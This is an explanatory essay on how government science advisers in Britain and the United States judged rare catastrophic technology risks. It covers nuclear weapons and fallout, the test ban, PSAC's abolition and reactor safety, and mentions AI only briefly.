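# How government science advisers have handled low-probability, catastrophic technology risks, from nuclear weapons to AI

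## What science advisory bodies do, and why rare catastrophes are hard to advise on

A science advisory body is a person or committee that a government appoints to give scientific advice but not to make decisions. Rulers have consulted scientists informally for centuries, but permanent posts at the top of government date from the Cold War. The United States appointed its first presidential science adviser in 1957, and Britain appointed its first chief scientific adviser for the whole government in 1964, according to *Science Advice to Governments* (Wilsdon, Allen and Paulavets, 2014), a briefing paper for an international conference of advisers.

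Science advisory bodies work mostly on routine matters such as food additives, flood defences and research budgets. A small part of their work concerns low-probability catastrophic risks, harms that are unlikely in any one year but too large to manage by trial and error. Since the 1940s, British and American advisers have had to judge such risks from nuclear weapons and reactors, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), pandemics, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and now advanced AI.

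### The kinds of body

INGSA (2023), an international network for people who work in government science advice, sorts advisory bodies into external ones such as academies, mandated ones such as expert committees, and internal ones such as chief advisers and in-house science services. Working closely with government can compromise a body's independence, but distance can limit its influence. Wilsdon and colleagues found that every country they looked at had difficulty keeping advice independent while still getting someone to listen to it.

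Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) is about as close to ministers as a scientist can be. The GCSA advises the prime minister and cabinet, heads the Government Office for Science and co-ordinates a network of departmental advisers. Someone in that job can speak to a minister the same day, and more bluntly than in a published report. But no one person is an expert in reactors, viruses and software, and advice given in conversation leaves little record for others to check.

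A council of outsiders has more breadth. The American one, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), dates from 1990; an earlier council, PSAC, served presidents from 1957 to 1973. Members keep their posts in universities and industry, so they are freer to say unwelcome things, but they serve part-time and have influence only while the president wants to hear from them. Wilsdon and colleagues note that most such councils concentrate on how the government should fund and organise research, which is a different job from warning it about a danger.

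Standing technical committees have deeper but narrower expertise. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counts over 70 scientific committees and councils in Britain, and the United States has hundreds. One American example is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A committee like this can follow one subject for decades, but it has no mandate to raise dangers outside that subject.

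In a crisis, Britain convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and chooses its members to suit the emergency, such as a flood, an ash cloud or a virus. SAGE can gather specialists within days, but it disbands when the emergency ends, so it doesn't help the country prepare for the next one. National academies work more slowly. The US National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect new members, assembles expert panels to write long public reports, which take too long to help a minister who needs an answer within days.

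Government testing institutes are the newest kind of science advisory body. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs researchers to test advanced AI models, so it can produce its own evidence, while a committee mostly reviews evidence from others. AISI cannot order a company to withhold a model, and it depends on companies for early access to their models.

### What independence consists of

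An adviser is independent to the extent that they are free from both the people they advise and the people whose work they judge. This depends on who appoints and removes the members of an advisory body, who pays, who chooses the questions, whether the members may publish, and what private interests they hold. A body can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

American law treats the five very unevenly. The main statute is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress passed after finding that committees had multiplied with little consistency or openness. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), of the Congressional Research Service, set out its rules in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The act generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal government. There were 1,021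 such committees in fiscal year 2023, and their advice is not binding. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Meetings must be open to the public, with 15 days' notice and detailed minutes, although an agency may close a meeting on certain grounds, such as protecting trade secrets. A committee's charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or another law sets a different term, according to a brochure from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system.

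The Act prescribes no procedure for appointing members, and agency heads have the final choice unless a statute or the president has said otherwise. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee and installed replacements. A federal judge found in March 2026 that the new committee was not fairly balanced and that the medical groups suing Kennedy would probably win on that point (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). The judge blocked 13 of the new members. Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that by early October the committee had not met since the order, and appeal judges were asking what legal authority the judge had for that remedy. The balance rule therefore has some force, but enforcing it in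 this case left the government with no working vaccine committee.

The sponsoring agency controls an advisory committee's funding and the questions it considers. It provides the staff and the meeting room, and one of its officers must approve every agenda and attend every meeting. The members therefore cannot formally meet on their own to discuss a hazard that the agency would rather leave alone. This is probably the Act's most serious limit on a committee that is supposed to notice rare dangers early.

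Publication is better protected, because any report a committee writes must go to the Library of Congress, where the public can read it. The president must also tell Congress how he proposes to act on a presidential committee's public recommendations, or why he proposes to do nothing. Other committees have no right to such a reply. Britain has been less open about catastrophic risk. A House of Lords select committee complained in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily" and so keeps risk assessments from the local bodies that would have to act on them.

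The Act's committees include two kinds of outside members. Special government employees give their own best judgement, and must disclose their finances and resolve conflicts of interest. Representatives speak for an industry, a union or some other group, and agencies do not review them for conflicts because they assume everyone knows whose interests they represent. Readers of a committee's advice need to know which kind of member wrote it.

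An official can also ignore the Act for a while. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists to write a report playing down the effects of climate change, and they worked in secret, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In January 2026, six months after the report, a judge ruled that the group was an advisory committee under the Act and that the department had formed it unlawfully, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

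None of these rules applies to a body made up entirely of civil servants. AISI is part of the British government, and ministers can move it between departments as they like. In July 2026 they announced that responsibility for it would move from the science department, which they were abolishing, to another part of government, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*.

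### Why a quiet record proves little

Even a perfectly independent adviser has hardly any data on rare events. Suppose a type of installation has run for thirty years without a disaster. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of thirty years without one is 0.999 to the power of 30, or 97%. If the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, the chance is still 74%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should, after those thirty years, give the lower risk a probability of only 57%.

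Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This bound is the risk *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives −*np* ≈ −3 when *p* is small, and so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the rule on surgeons who reported operations with no deaths and concluded that the operations were safe. Thirty years without an event are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 10%. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an event, or 3,000 installation-years if the installations are alike and fail independently, which may not be true.

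The rule gives an upper bound and should not be used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it to make a later decision, and recommends using all the available information, including what people knew before the trials began. In practice, that means near misses, component failures and physical reasoning. For a technology only a few years old, physical reasoning may be most of the available information.

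The likelihood of harms that would kill everyone is also hard to judge from past experience. Anyone alive to look back would find no such catastrophe, whether the danger had been small or large.

### Estimates that rest on an argument

When experience runs out, experts calculate. They build a model of how the disaster could happen and come back with a number, sometimes a very small one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this number is the probability of the disaster *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

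P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

and the experts have supplied only P(X|A). Suppose they claim a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The first term comes to just under one in a billion and the second to one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

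To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at retractions in biomedical journals. One statistical estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Biomedicine may be sloppier than physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted, and physicists have made large errors even when they knew the stakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction in one of the ingredients.

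Their closest example is a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which some people feared might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. A key part of the safety case used an argument with about thirty steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. An error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that expert arguments can fail, but it doesn't suggest that a technology is dangerous whenever the argument for its safety is flawed.

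That leaves P(X|not A) as the weakest part of the formula, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. The answer depends on it heavily: if it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk in the worked example is only two in a billion, double the experts' figure. A government cannot use the formula to find out how large a risk is, but the formula does show that extremely small claimed probabilities carry almost no information beyond "the experts think this is safe". A physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

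A critic might object that this reasoning would count against even dropping a pencil, since no one can rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. This seems right, but it leaves scientists with the hard question of which mechanisms are plausible.

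The remedies they suggest are practical. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance of error, because both would have to fail. Other people can redo the calculations. A "red team" can try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" attempts a neutral assessment, and the two can then take turns criticising each other's work. These checks work better if the checkers do not share the training and hopes of the people they are checking, so independence matters for accuracy as well as propriety.

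### Judging advice after the event

For rare events, the outcome is little evidence of whether the advice was good. Advice that leads to costly action against a harm that never comes gets called a false alarm, and a harm that arrives without adequate advice gets called a missed warning. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would fully prevent a loss of £1 trillion. It is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,000, so an adviser who correctly puts the chance at 1 in 100 should recommend it. But 99 times out of 100 the loss would not have happened anyway, and the adviser will look like an alarmist.

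*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) turns this into the principle that the larger the possible harm, the less it should take for a warning to get a serious hearing. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overrode engineers who had warned against launching. The engineers were relying on qualitative judgement rather than large statistical trials, but the managers still had to choose. The standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop anything by claiming a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That meets the objection as stated, but a high claimed probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and the formula of Ord and colleagues gives reason to doubt confident alarm as well as confident reassurance.

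Governments seem to give unlikely, high-impact risks too little weight. The Lords committee found that official British risk assessment was biased against such risks and that ministers had little incentive to spend money on preventing them. Its evidence shows how hard it can be to say whether a warning was missed. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade before Covid-19, but had also projected "100 fatalities" from a new infectious disease. British planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version of a risk they find plausible enough to plan for, but the public easily mistakes it for a forecast.

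It is fairer to judge the advisers by what they could have known at the time. Five questions make that test usable for cases as different as nuclear fallout and AI.

1. What did the government ask? Advisers often get the blame for not answering something that nobody put to them.
2. What evidence existed then, including evidence that the advisers did not look for?
3. Did they state their uncertainty, or did a range turn into a single figure on its way to the minister?
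4. How independent were they, on each of the five counts?
5. Did the decision follow the advice? A government can ignore good advice or obey bad advice, and it can also act as advised for reasons that have nothing to do with the science.

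## Advice on nuclear weapons and fallout, 1942 to 1973

### The question of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat might start nuclear fusion in the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough for it to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

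Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

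The fullest early version of the argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. For each nitrogen nucleus, the heating rate is

gain = ½ N ⟨σv⟩ Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, σ is the effective target area for fusion, and Q is the energy from one reaction. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

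Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger: nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and all of this energy stayed in the air as heat. The safety factor was still above 1 at every temperature. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. That is roughly 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million.

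A bomb would also have to heat enough air at once. Helium nuclei from the nitrogen reaction travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would escape from a smaller hot sphere and take their energy with them. Heating a sphere of air with that radius to 10 MeV would require fissioning more than a million kilograms of bomb material completely, compared with about one kilogram fissioned in the Trinity test of July 1945.

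The paper was still cautious. Its abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, allows that weapons that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" might reach dangerous temperatures, and Teller was already promoting a much bigger bomb. The paper adds that even then another form of radiation loss would stop the reaction, but it ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

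Only people working on the bomb checked the question before Trinity. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that secrecy ruled out external review and that scientists who wanted the weapon for their country were vulnerable to motivated thinking. The closest thing to outside criticism was a letter to Bethe in March 1946, before an underwater test at Bikini Atoll, from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied high pressures. Bridgman wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk looked weak to an outsider, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

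The hydrogen bomb prompted a second check. Teller thought Gregory Breit of Yale was the ideal person to do it, according to *Gregory Breit* (Hull, 1998), a memoir by a former student who worked on the calculations. Breit's group worked in secret and concluded that there would be no runaway reaction, provided that some new experiments came out well, which they did. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Officials did not tell the experimenters directly why they wanted the measurements.

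The best-known part of the story is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, her article said that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, that there had been no chance of disaster at all, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. LA-602 contains only a ratio of energies, not a probability, so Compton's figure could not have come from that kind of analysis. If he did set a limit of three in a million, he was accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting future generations.

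Ord doubts that the scientists managed the risk well, because their Castle Bravo calculation was wrong by a factor of three even though they had spent far longer on it. This is a fair criticism of their procedure. But while a threefold error could have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, it would not have come close to making up the million-fold shortfall in the energy needed to heat the air. Bethe had good grounds for confidence. The fault was that a few people with a stake in the answer settled the question in secret for everyone else, and got the measurements only afterwards.

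### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

After the war, Congress gave control of nuclear weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and set up a committee of nine scientists and engineers, appointed by the president, to advise it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would use a fission explosion to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

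Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, AEC intelligence staff and others. All eight supported further work on nuclear weapons. In their joint text, they asked for studies of how to produce more fissile material, more work on battlefield weapons, and continued work on "boosted" fission bombs, which contain a little fusion fuel (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

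They wrote that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the Super within five years, though only a full test would show whether a design worked. A working design could be made more powerful by adding deuterium, which was cheap, so the only limit on its power was what an aircraft or ship could carry. They expected the weapon to destroy hundreds of square miles, but were unsure whether it would cost less than destroying the same area with fission bombs. All eight opposed an all-out effort "at the present moment" and wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

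They disagreed about how binding the refusal should be. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending an unconditional commitment. They argued that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its radioactivity might have global effects. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example, though they did not claim it would stop the Russians.

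The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. Its policy is more conditional than the majority's, although its moral language is stronger ("necessarily an evil thing considered in any light"). Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and that the American stockpile would be enough for retaliation.

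The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer before the meeting that he deplored the prospect of the weapon but could not conclude that the country should refrain from building it. The report mentions only that he was in Europe.

The advice mixed physics, military judgement and ethics. The physicists had no special authority on the ethics, but they separated most of the technical account from their recommendations, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. They also gave odds of success, which many later advisers have avoided. Those odds proved reasonable, though partly by luck, because the design the physicists had in mind never worked. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

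The commissioners were divided. They told President Truman in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman asked his secretaries of state and defence and the AEC chairman to advise him. He met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, the date of the decision given in Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, and told the AEC to go ahead. He seems to have decided this because the Russians could build the weapon too.

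Oppenheimer later lost his position, in part because of this advice. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past Communist associations. At the hearing in 1954, the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the majority annex. According to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer conceded that "It opposed the program." Robb also pressed him on whether the committee had been unanimous, a question to which Seaborg's letter was relevant.

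A three-man board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed, four to one. They cited his character and associations and denied that they were punishing him for his opinions. But advisers who read the transcript could see that confidential advice, given in answer to an official question, might be used as evidence against them five years later. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

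Historians and scientists have disagreed about the 1949 advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct. He reasoned that the United States had many fission bombs, and would soon have some very large ones, so it could have waited for the Soviet Union to move first and then caught up without serious danger.

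The opposing view is that Soviet work made the advice moot. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began working on it in 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness and continued its work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953 and a full two-stage weapon in 1955. This history weakens the case for leading by example and for Fermi and Rabi's pledge. It weakens the military argument much less, because the majority had allowed for a Soviet bomb and explained why America could tolerate one.

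American testing may have helped the Soviet designers. In 1990, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that debris from the first American test could have shown them the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. Soviet designers denied learning it that way. York's reading seems the stronger on what the committee claimed, but it depends on an untested guess about how Stalin would have behaved with a temporary monopoly of the weapon.

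### Fallout and the radiation reports of 1956

Fallout, the hazard that did materialise, got less attention than the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, which physicists were ruling out. Six days before Trinity, Oppenheimer approved a plan to evacuate nearby residents if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive. The daily limit at the time was 0.1 roentgens. Monitors concentrated on radiation from outside the body rather than radioactive material that people might inhale or eat. The army had tents and trucks ready, along with a press release that would have blamed gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

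The Castle Bravo test made fallout a public issue in March 1954, when it contaminated inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The AEC built and tested the weapons, paid for much of the research on their hazards and told the public that the tests were safe, so critics had reason to want a second opinion. The US National Academy of Sciences began a study with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and the British government asked its Medical Research Council (MRC) for another. Both bodies published their reports in June 1956.

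The academy's geneticists concluded that any dose of radiation to the reproductive organs would cause some harmful mutations, so no level was strictly safe for future generations. They recommended that people receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources before the age of 30. They estimated that nuclear testing at the recent rate would contribute about 0.1 roentgen over those 30 years, though the true figure could be five times that or a fifth of it. Medical X-rays contributed about 3 roentgens and natural background radiation about 4.

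The MRC's committee also found that fallout added very little to the natural dose. It was more worried about strontium-90, which the body stores in bone, and warned that heavier testing of hydrogen bombs might eventually harm a small number of people. Supporters of testing could accurately quote the small doses in both reports, and opponents the finding that no dose was harmless. A tiny average risk across the world's population can still mean thousands of victims, and geneticists could not tell governments how many victims would be acceptable for the sake of a weapons test.

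In a 2007 article based on records of the academy's study, the historian Jacob Hamblin found that the text, despite its reputation for detachment, came out of careful negotiation between academy scientists, the AEC and the MRC. The agreement among the scientists was also fragile. In 1955 the AEC had kept an inconvenient geneticist, Hermann Muller, from presenting a paper at a United Nations conference. Muller was a Nobel prizewinner and later joined the genetics panel. The AEC also controlled much of the data and employed one of the panel's leading experts on mutations in mice.

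None of this shows that the AEC dictated the conclusions, and it would hardly have chosen the finding that no dose was safe. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has instead accused the geneticists of exaggerating the danger and hiding how widely their estimates differed, partly to attract research money. Other scientists dispute his reading. On the five counts of independence, the academy's study did well on funding and publication but less well on access to evidence, which any such list should include when the subject is secret.

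The two reports were right that the average dose was low, but they paid little attention to what was probably the largest harm to Americans from the Nevada tests. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that it would cause about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,000 to 212,000. Most thyroid cancers are curable. Studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not found the inherited damage that most worried the geneticists, although it may exist at a level too low to detect.

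### PSAC, Zuckerman and the test ban

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, with James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as its first chairman. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes the main job of the committee and the presidential science staff as giving independent advice that could counterbalance the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. In an early case, the AEC and the Pentagon opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and until then Eisenhower had heard little technical advice from anyone else. In April 1958 PSAC told him that a ban, if inspectors could verify it, would on balance favour the United States, which was ahead in weapon design.

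Verification was hardest for underground tests, because an underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. Scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to see whether instruments could tell the two apart. They relied mainly on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every seismograph should record a push first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some seismographs record a pull first. The experts agreed that about 170 land stations and 10 ships could identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of events the stations could not identify.

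This estimate rested almost entirely on one fully contained American explosion, of 1.7 kilotons. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, which showed that the first push was harder to detect at a distance than the experts had supposed. Earthquakes of the relevant size were also more common than they had supposed. The proposed network could achieve the performance they had promised at 5 kilotons only at about 20 kilotons. When American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected bad faith and at first refused to discuss it.

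Opponents of the ban then found another problem. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by a factor of perhaps 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. When the United States tried this with a small nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the cavity muffled the explosion by a factor of about 70. Latter and his ally Teller had a motive to look for flaws because they wanted testing to continue, but the flaw they found was real, and the Geneva experts had missed it. The experts erred in presenting a threshold as firm when they had only one good data point.

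Later evidence suggested that a test ban would be easier to verify. By 1962 better instruments had improved long-range detection, and American seismologists had lowered their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes, so there were fewer doubtful events to inspect. The United States cut its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where verification was easy, but allowed them underground. The treaty ended most of the fallout from testing but did not slow weapons development much, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

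Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing in the Second World War, was one of Britain's advisers on the ban. He became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in 1960. Harold Wilson's new government made him the first GCSA in 1964, and he held the post until 1971. Like PSAC, he distrusted the weapons laboratories. He later wrote that scientists in those laboratories drove the arms race more than generals did, because they kept proposing new warheads and then finding military reasons for them.

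Zuckerman argued mostly in private while in office and published his sharpest criticism about a decade after he left. This kept his access to ministers, but Parliament and the public had little chance to weigh his advice while it could still affect decisions. American advisers in the same period made their criticism public while still in office.

### How PSAC ended

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) gave its advice confidentially. By the late 1960s, some members had concluded that two expensive projects were technically unsound, and they were unwilling to let the agencies that wanted to build them be the only ones arguing in public.

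The first project was a defence against ballistic missiles. In March 1968 Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin published an article in Scientific American on how an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other simple measures. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin calls the article a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. President Nixon proposed a revised system, Safeguard, in 1969, and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited an expert committee's report in support. The physicist Sidney Drell, a member of that committee, publicly objected that Foster was crediting them with recommendations "that in fact we did not make", according to *Invoking the Experts*, Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the dispute. The Senate approved Safeguard by a single vote.

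The other project was a supersonic airliner, which the government was paying Boeing to develop. Garwin chaired a review for Nixon in March 1969 that recommended ending the subsidy because of the aircraft's noise and poor economics. The White House kept the report secret and continued to support the project. Garwin then testified to Congress against the airliner, using public information, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The government released his report that August, after a lawsuit.

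In hindsight, the advisers look right about both projects. Safeguard's only working site opened in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. The Anglo-French Concorde was built and flown, but it never earned back its development costs.

Nixon saw the testimony as disloyalty. On 26 January 1973 the White House announced the end of PSAC, the science adviser's post and the Office of Science and Technology, and gave some of the adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) confirms that an immediate reason was that past and present PSAC members, "ostensibly speaking as private citizens", had challenged Nixon's programmes. Nixon could abolish PSAC easily because it existed at his pleasure, whereas the General Advisory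 Committee was established by statute, so Truman could ignore its advice but could not abolish it.

Defenders of the White House reasonably argued that a president who expects his advisers to campaign against him will stop sharing information with them, so later advisers will know less. But when officials quote confidential advice selectively, as Foster did, the advisers' silence misleads Congress. PSAC had no agreed rule for such cases. A right to publish its unclassified findings after a fixed delay might have spared its members from having to choose between staying silent and publicly opposing the president.

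The presidency had no science office of its own for three years, until Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976. Because the office was created by law, a president can no longer abolish it without Congress. Rebuilding an outside council took longer. Ronald Reagan had a small one that reported to his science adviser rather than to him, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush set up PCAST to advise the president directly. Like PSAC, PCAST rests on an executive order, and the president chooses its members.

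## Advice on reactor accidents, 1957 to 2026

### A worst case without a probability

Every atmospheric bomb test released fallout, but a power reactor releases much radioactivity only in a serious accident. In the 1950s, McCullough, Mills and Teller noted in an early paper on reactor safety that there had been essentially no accidents with serious consequences, so deciding what risk was acceptable took judgement.

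Congress wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be, because private insurers would not cover all of a very large loss. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated civil reactors, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to study the question and published the results in March 1957. The study, usually called WASH-740 after its document number, considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth as much as the large reactors of the 1970s. In the worst case, half of the core's radioactive material would escape in unfavourable weather. The accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Later that year Congress limited the industry's liability for any one accident to $560 million, less than a tenth of that damage.

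The study was much less informative about likelihood. The official abstract of WASH-740, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, calls a catastrophic accident "extremely unlikely". The specialists consulted for the study guessed at probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The highest and lowest guesses differed by a factor of 10,000, and no calculation supported any of them.

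Readers remembered the estimated deaths but not how unlikely such an accident was. When Brookhaven repeated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the bigger reactors companies were then ordering, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish this result, and critics obtained the working papers only in 1973. Withholding the papers probably hurt the AEC's reputation more than the figures alone would have.

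### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The AEC also took advice on individual reactors. In 1947 it set up a committee of outside experts under Edward Teller, who later said it was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the committee merged with a second one to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which still exists. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) trace how the ACRS got its legal powers in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. Richard Meserve used to chair the US nuclear regulator.

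In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, near Detroit. The ACRS told the AEC in an internal report that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public, and recommended more experiments. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor. It offered to show its congressional oversight committee the report only if the members kept it confidential, and they rejected that condition. In August the AEC voted three to one to allow construction, provided that the applicants settled the safety questions before operating the reactor.

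In 1957 Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) into law. The committee had to review every application for a commercial reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to publish its reports unless they contained classified information. The AEC had objected that publicity would make the advice less candid. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because other people could read them. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) worked on the assumption that advice would be more candid if it stayed private, and its members ended up in conflict with the White House.

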